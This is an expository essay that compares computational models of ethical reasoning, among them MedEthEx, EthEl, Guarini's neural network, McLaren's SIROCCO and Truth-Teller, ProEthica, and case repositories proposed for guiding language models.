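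Scoring a case also takes a lot of moral judgment. MedEthEx asks the user questions and converts the answers into numbers, but someone still has to decide, for example, that the fourth patient's refusal comes from depression and not from a considered view of his own life. If the refusal were fully autonomous, MedEthEx would recommend accepting it instead. Meier, Hein and colleagues later trained another advisory program on clinical cases using the same three principles, and in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* they too described turning the principles into usable inputs as difficult.

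### EthEl and the Nao robot

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) saw MedEthEx as a first step toward machines that could deal with people in need of care in an ethically sensitive way. The Andersons' next step, after the symposium, was EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication. EthEl has to decide when to remind a patient and, if the patient ignores the reminders, when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons treated both actions as counterparts of "try again" in the original dilemma.

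The overseer enters when the medication is due, the most good it could do, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to occur or that good to be lost. EthEl uses these to update the scores as time passes. Suppose a missed pill could do severe harm after four hours, and the danger grows steadily. At noon, when the pill is due, a reminder would interfere with the patient for no gain. By one o'clock, reminding scores +0.5 on non-maleficence and not reminding scores −0.5. This difference of 1 satisfies the third clause if reminding is no more than 2 worse on autonomy.

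Unlike MedEthEx, which only advises a person, EthEl acts on its own conclusions. By 2010, Anderson and Anderson had programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find and talk to the patient, bring the medication and e-mail the overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

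Anderson and Anderson state the robot's principle without the condition about autonomy that MedEthEx learned. The robot should challenge the patient whenever failing to do so would allow harm or seriously violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The overseer's inputs don't include the patient's reasons either, so the robot would treat a man with religious objections to antibiotics like a man who had forgotten his pills. That may be acceptable for a reminder system, since the doctor who gets the e-mail can ask the patient why he refused. But omitting the condition removes the protection that decided half of the original 18 cases.

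### Would one duty be enough?

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the philosophers Comstock and Lucas object that a care robot may eventually need only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare. Satisficing means choosing something good enough, even if it isn't the best possible. They imagine a program, HedonMed, that would start from the same expert judgments as EthEl and at first give similar answers. It would respect patients' autonomy because feeling in control is a large part of a good life. When it lacked the time or information to calculate, it would fall back on rules of thumb resembling Ross's duties. If one duty gives the same verdicts in the Andersons' own healthcare case, the other duties seem unnecessary.

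The learned clauses don't add up the scores for the three duties. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, trying again totals 3 and accepting his refusal totals −2, yet accepting is the right answer. Comstock and Lucas describe EthEl as adding the scores, which makes it look closer to HedonMed than it is.

The best reply to the objection is that the early agreement proves very little, because HedonMed's designers would set its initial values to produce it. To get the antibiotic case right, HedonMed would have to count the man's control over his own body as contributing more to his welfare than staying alive. One could define welfare that broadly, but HedonMed would still need a way to settle the conflict between autonomy and the man's other interests within its single duty. Under a narrower definition, its verdict would differ from the ethicists'.

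Comstock and Lucas accept this. They expect HedonMed to diverge from EthEl as it gathers information, and to override autonomy on rare occasions. They treat expert intuitions as a starting point that may turn out to be wrong, while the Andersons treat them as the test a principle has to pass. The disagreement has little practical effect for now, because Comstock and Lucas think the technology for HedonMed isn't available and that a machine should begin with rules like Ross's.

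### Guarini's network

Guarini was trying to understand how people reason about ethics, as he wrote in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), rather than to build an adviser. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he tried out Dancy's suggestion that a neural network could manage without principles.

Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence and retains information from earlier steps. In the version he described in 2013, every case involves Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. A case can also include any of six motives, such as revenge or self-defense, and any of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. Each person, action, motive and consequence has its own string of numbers.

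The network receives a case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defense", it first receives the numbers for "Jill" and passes them through 24 hidden units between the input and the output. It copies the hidden units' values into 24 memory units, which feed back into the hidden units when the numbers for "kills" arrive. This repeats until the case ends. Training pushes the single output toward 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. The training data include no moral rules or labels showing which cases are alike.

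Guarini tried two ways of training his networks. In the first, the target output stays at zero until the network has processed the whole case. In the second, the network also learns to classify parts of the case as they come in. The second was always faster and worked for some networks he couldn't train with the first.

The philosopher Wendell Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that in the 2006 experiment Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more. The training cases included one in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, classed as permissible, and one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money, classed as impermissible. The network was relatively good at classifying the new cases, but it was sensitive to its training examples and could become biased toward one sex if Jack and Jill didn't appear in exactly matching cases. MedEthEx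 can't develop this bias, because its inputs don't include who the people are.

Wallach left open whether more training cases would remove such biases. Researchers have since trained far larger systems to make moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built and tested one of these, the open-source system Delphi, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Guarini was less concerned about these biases than about his network's inability to give a reason for its verdict or reconsider it.

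### Revising a verdict with contrast cases

People often test a moral judgment with contrast cases, which are alike except in one respect. If they judge the two cases differently, they ask whether that one difference justifies the different verdicts, and if it doesn't, they change one of them. Suppose the network classifies an act as permissible when Jack does it but impermissible when Jill does it for the same reason and with the same result. Someone who sees both outputs will object that it doesn't matter who acted, and will correct one of the outputs.

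That correction relies on the general claim that a person's sex is irrelevant to whether the act is permissible. A claim of this kind seems hard to avoid, since the two cases don't determine which differences matter. A programmer can correct the label and retrain the network, but the network can't detect the problem or determine which label is wrong. Guarini argued that a designer who builds a moral agent without this ability is assuming that the original training was perfect.

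Guarini therefore concluded that a network might classify some nontrivial cases without principles, but that reclassifying them is more problematic. He thinks particularists have some insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principles. The experiment supports only this modest conclusion, because a small network's inability to revise its verdicts doesn't prove that every system without explicit principles would have the same trouble. The way people use contrast cases is stronger evidence than the experiment.

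### Similarity inside the network

Guarini later trained a network on 59 cases, tested it on 267 and examined what it had learned. He was interested in an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson asks you to imagine waking up to find that someone has kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. She argued that if you may do so, then a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another.

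Guarini labeled the training cases so that one person may let another die to escape an imposed burden but may not kill for the same purpose. The network followed this pattern in all 33 test cases of each kind. He then examined the values of the 24 hidden units, which place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. The distance between two points can measure how similarly the network represents the two cases. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output for it was "impermissible".

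To explain this, Guarini tested the two features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, though he had never trained it on that bare description. When he replaced the action with a meaningless string of numbers and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He inferred that killing counts against an act, that escaping a burden counts in its favor, and that their balance shifts between the hidden units and the output. He calls these contributory standards, which work much like Ross's duties.

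Adding killing to a case usually moved it in the same direction, which is evidence against the view that the network treats each case as an indivisible whole. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain why similarity between cases comes in degrees. But Guarini built the cases from a small set of phrases and chose the verdicts himself. If his verdicts already followed contributory standards, the network may simply have learned those standards. He used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how a group of points is spread out, and acknowledged that another distance measure might give different results.

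The network also needs someone to have named the relevant features. Rape and slavery have no phrase in common, but a person who learns what autonomy is can see that both violate it. Guarini admits that his network couldn't do this. It would need new training cases that mention autonomy, and probably a second system to recognize when a case involves autonomy.

Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts that such a network can't represent reasons explicitly or offer them to anyone. He proposes that higher-level processes could use its similarity judgments for case-based reasoning. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO find similarities using categories and event descriptions that people wrote by hand, whereas Guarini's network develops its own measure of similarity while learning to classify. It could, for instance, pick out letting someone die to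 escape a burden as a useful comparison for killing for the same purpose. A person or another program would then have to decide whether the resemblance is a good reason to change the verdict.

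## What McLaren said case-based reasoning can and cannot do

McLaren's programs stop short of a verdict, and that fits McLaren's account of why ethics is hard to program. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, gave three reasons:

1. Ethical reasoning depends on abstract principles that people can't easily apply by formal deduction, so the favorite tools of logicians don't work.
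2. Philosophers have never agreed on one ethical theory, and every candidate is hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation.
3. The premises and beliefs that people use in moral decisions vary widely and are often tied up with religion, and nobody fully understands them.

McLaren repeated them almost word for word in a chapter with the same title, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), for a book that the Andersons edited.

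The claim about logic is too strong. MedEthEx uses logical clauses, and they work once someone has scored the case. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write ethical principles in a formal logic and derive "test propositions", factual claims that must be true for an action to be ethical. Someone still has to find out whether they are true. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, had described the difficulty more exactly, as a gap between open-textured principles and concrete facts. Logic can be applied once someone has bridged that gap, and the links SIROCCO stores between code provisions and events record where experts have done so.

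Comparing cases does not require an agreed theory, as the National Commission's experience suggests, but it still relies on the simplifying assumptions. Whoever encodes a dilemma for Truth-Teller has to decide which reasons to include, and that decision is no less subjective than scoring pleasure for JEREMY.

People's varied beliefs are less of a problem for a program that doesn't need to represent them. MedEthEx can recommend accepting a religious refusal of antibiotics without knowledge of the religion, since the user only has to report that the refusal is autonomous. SIROCCO avoids much of the problem because it covers only a profession with a written code. Neither method would help much with questions where the beliefs themselves are in dispute, such as whether abortion is permissible.

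### Deciding, advising and teaching

In the 2006 article, McLaren asked how machines could support humans in ethical reasoning or, "even more significantly", replace them. McLaren's own programs only offer support.

Sometimes SIROCCO shouldn't suggest anything, because even the best match among its stored cases may not be much like the new problem. McLaren and Ashley (2001) added three metarules, which are rules about the program's own matching, to help it decide when to report that it has too little knowledge to make a suggestion. Such a rule might reject a match that covers only one of the five events in a stored case. In experiments, the metarules improved the program's advice overall. They protect an engineer from irrelevant advice more than from bad advice, because an obsolete opinion can still match the facts perfectly.

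At the 2005 symposium, McLaren also presented plans for an intelligent ethics tutor based on one of the two existing programs. Colleagues at Pittsburgh had already done related work. Ashley and Keefer (1996), in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, compared how novices and more experienced reasoners argue about practical dilemmas. McLaren's 2011 chapter cites PETE, an ethics teaching program that Goldin, Ashley and Pinkus introduced in 2001.

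These programs look useful for teaching, because a student may learn more without a verdict. Students could simply copy the answer that the coach must report Sammie's age, but if the program points out that a client depends on a lawyer more than rival teams depend on a coach, they still have to work out what follows. Responding to what students write would be the hard part, because Truth-Teller and SIROCCO work only with encoded cases. A tutor built on either would have to limit students to a fixed vocabulary or use a separate method to interpret their prose.

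### One patient and four programs

McLaren's 2011 chapter cites the Andersons' 2005 papers, including one on MedEthEx, but nothing by Guarini. One can still compare all of the designs by giving them the same case.

Suppose a woman with a badly infected hand refuses surgery, understanding that she will probably die without it. Her sister, who distrusts surgeons, has answered half of the doctor's questions for her. The doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change her mind. Only MedEthEx covers this type of dilemma. The outputs given here for the other programs are guesses, based on the assumption that someone has given each program suitable vocabulary and cases.

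| | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | This case and a second one, with the reasons in each | A comparison: both patients may die, but only this one has a relative who may be pressuring her |
| SIROCCO | A chronology of this case, and a stock of decided cases with the experts' reasoning | A provision on voluntary consent, and an earlier opinion about a domineering husband |
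| MedEthEx | Scores for both actions on three duties, and training cases with verdicts | "Try again", and the clause that supports it |
| Guarini's network | A sequence of phrases, and training cases with verdicts | A number near −1, meaning that it would be wrong to accept the refusal |

MedEthEx's answer depends on how the user judges the sister's influence. If it means that the refusal isn't fully autonomous, trying again is better by 4 on non-maleficence and worse by 2 on autonomy, and the third clause supports trying again. If the woman has made up her own mind, accepting her refusal is better by 3 on autonomy, which the first clause supports. The program can settle the conflict between the duties, but the doctor is mainly unsure about the sister's influence and has to resolve that before entering the scores. An earlier opinion about a relative's influence might be more useful, because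 the experts would have explained which facts made the influence improper.

The doctor may also want to know the reason for an answer. Truth-Teller's output consists of reasons, SIROCCO can show which events the experts relied on, and MedEthEx can cite a clause. The network produces only a number, so Guarini had to examine the hidden units and run extra cases to work out what had affected its output.

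Suppose the case also included an unfamiliar fact, that the infection is contagious and the woman shares a ward with people who have weak immune systems. MedEthEx would give the same verdict as before, because its scores cover only the patient. It also can't abstain, because its clauses support at least one of the two actions for any whole-number differences between −4 and 4. Guarini's network classified a case as permissible even after he had replaced the action with a meaningless string of numbers. Truth-Teller would mention the other patients if the person encoding the case had included them. Only SIROCCO has rules for declining to answer, and they would help only if the new fact made the match look poor.

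### Cases and principles in the same program

The Andersons and McLaren both use principles and cases together. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson call their approach "case-supported principle-based behavior" because the principles come from verdicts on cases. Each case in McLaren's SIROCCO includes the code provisions that the board applied, and a new opinion adds to what a provision means.

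*Capturing the Dialectic Between Principles and Cases* (2004) describes a view long held by philosophers and lawyers that principles inform decisions about specific cases and those decisions inform the principles in turn. *Computational ethics* proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium.

MedEthEx generalizes during training and then needs only the clauses. SIROCCO keeps the cases and leaves the generalizing to whoever reads them with a new problem in mind. The difference matters when a new case raises a question nobody asked during training. One of the Andersons' patients refused chemotherapy because he had convinced himself that he had no cancer. A doctor who wonders whether ordinary wishful thinking counts as the same thing could learn something from his story, but the scores record only that his refusal wasn't fully autonomous.

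### The missing verdict

A program that never recommends an action can still be a useful adviser to someone who has to choose one. Whichever program the doctor in the illustration uses, the doctor has to make the hardest judgment, the one about the sister. A program that helps with that judgment may be more useful than one that needs it as an input.

A machine that acts alone needs more than a list of precedents. When a patient ignores a reminder, EthEl must either notify the doctor or wait, and the list doesn't settle which. A designer could have the robot copy the verdict of the closest precedent or take a vote among the closest five, but its decision would then depend on how the program measures closeness.

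### Which similarities matter

Any two cases are alike in countless ways. The woman with the infected hand might resemble one earlier patient in age and job, and another in having a forceful sister. To decide which case is closer, one has to know already that pressure matters here and that a person's job doesn't. A critic can therefore argue that the judgment comes from applying a principle and that the comparison adds nothing.

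McLaren answers that the experts' own links between principles and facts show which facts are relevant, and SIROCCO did better when it used them. The critic is right that the program needs more than a collection of cases. But the links only record which facts have mattered, and don't provide a rule for ranking them, which Ross thought nobody could supply.

Kim and colleagues think moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based. They point out that a person who can reason that it's wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary can also reason that it's wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, apparently by applying one rule to both. This shows that names don't matter, but SIROCCO also ignores names, since it matches people by their roles. The difficult part of applying the rule is deciding which lies are gratuitous, and comparing cases is one way to do that.

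Links from past cases help less with facts that no expert has ruled on. For example, the engineering board might have applied its public safety provision to weak supports and unsafe buildings, but not to an engineer who finds that a city's new traffic software sends more trucks past a school. The old cases suggest whether the provision covers that engineer, but the reader has to decide how far they extend.

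### Inherited mistakes

A board's approval doesn't make an act right, and Kim and colleagues make this kind of argument against systems that learn values from data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and replied with racist messages when some of them sent it racist messages. Learning from professional ethicists, as the Andersons did, doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which ethicists' intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. They add that learning principles from the data would be circular, because one needs those principles to judge the data. They want designers to start from principles that ethical theory can justify independently, and to use machine learning only to establish facts.

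The argument applies to SIROCCO too, since its opinions are also the judgments of fallible experts. But a mistake in a case-based program stays attached to a particular opinion, which people can read, dispute and remove. In MedEthEx, a mistake is harder to trace and may spread further. Each of its four clauses rests on one of the four training cases. The case of the man who refused chemotherapy is the only support for the third clause, which settles six of the 18 possible cases. If the ethicists were wrong about him, the program could be wrong about the other five, and a user who read the clause wouldn't know that it came from his case.

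Independent principles are also less reliable than they sound. Kim and colleagues don't try to defend their principles beyond briefly explaining why they find them reasonable, and philosophers' judgments about what is reasonable may be biased too. It seems better to check principles and precedents against each other than to trust either completely, but SIROCCO has no procedure for this, so its users and the board would have to do it.

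### Encoding by hand, and ProEthica

Encoding the board's whole archive by hand, as SIROCCO would require, is a lot of work. People who know what answer they want may also encode a case in a way that produces it. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, tried to reduce this risk in MoralDM, a program that models human moral decisions. They used a natural language system to translate the test stories into formal descriptions.

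Large language models have made such translation much more practical. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, built on McLaren's 2003 work to make a tool for professional ethics committees. A language model reads a case from the engineering board in three passes. In the first, it extracts the people's roles, the circumstances and the available resources, such as code provisions. In the second, it extracts principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and in the third, actions and events in order. An ontology (a formal set of definitions) limits what the model may put under each heading, and a person reviews the results after each pass.

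Rauch and Weber demonstrate this on the board's Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of AI. The model extracted 134 items. The reviewer changed five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal link. ProEthica then identified conflicts, such as between delivering on time and validating the work, and listed five alternatives for the engineer, including hiring a specialist or declining the project. It also compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

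This takes far less labor than writing every item by hand, but some of the items are already moral judgments, or close to it. For example, anyone who accepts the item "Engineer lacks AI competence" has mostly decided that the engineer acted wrongly. The board's discussion can support such an item in a decided case, but in a new case the model has only the story, so the reviewer has to notice if the model has added a judgment that isn't in it.

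Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested whether ProEthica could find the precedents that the board had cited. On 119 cases, their structured methods recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the random rate. If a program listed ten of the other 118 cases at random, it would find about 8% of the cited precedents, so 3 times that rate is about 25% and 8 times is about 68%. At the lower end, an engineer who relied on the list would miss most of the precedents the board had cited.

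The structured methods also did better than a program that compared sections of the opinions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. That program is harder to beat than random selection, so the result suggests that the structure itself is useful, much as McLaren found when he removed the experts' links from SIROCCO. But citations are an imperfect standard, because the board may have overlooked a relevant opinion, and a program gets no credit for finding it.

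ProEthica computes similarity separately for each of the nine components. A user can therefore look for cases with the same principles but different actions, and can see which items produced a match, though the tool doesn't settle which similarities matter. Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports that evaluators with engineering training found each of the tool's five views of a case helpful, but this doesn't show that they would make better decisions with it.

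### Precedents for language models

Precedents could also guide how a language model behaves. In constitutional AI, developers train a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed supplementing such principles with a collection of judged cases, and worked through the first steps for legal advice. One of their starting cases came from an online forum, where the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asked about legal strategy.

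They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which kind of response would be appropriate: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer or a follow-up question. The experts named facts that would affect their choice, such as whether children play the game and what the advertisers do with the data. A language model then wrote variations on the case. In one, the advertisers collect no data; in another, they collect it independently; in a third, they share it with the company. These are the "what if" questions that the ethicists had found missing from Truth-Teller, and a model can now produce them easily.

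In the last step, members of the public would judge which responses are acceptable and improve the cases. Feng and colleagues proposed this step, and they didn't test whether a model would give better answers with the finished collection. Because the cases stay outside the model, a community could use its own collection or move it to a new model without retraining. The model would still have to choose between conflicting precedents, and Feng and colleagues don't offer a method for this.
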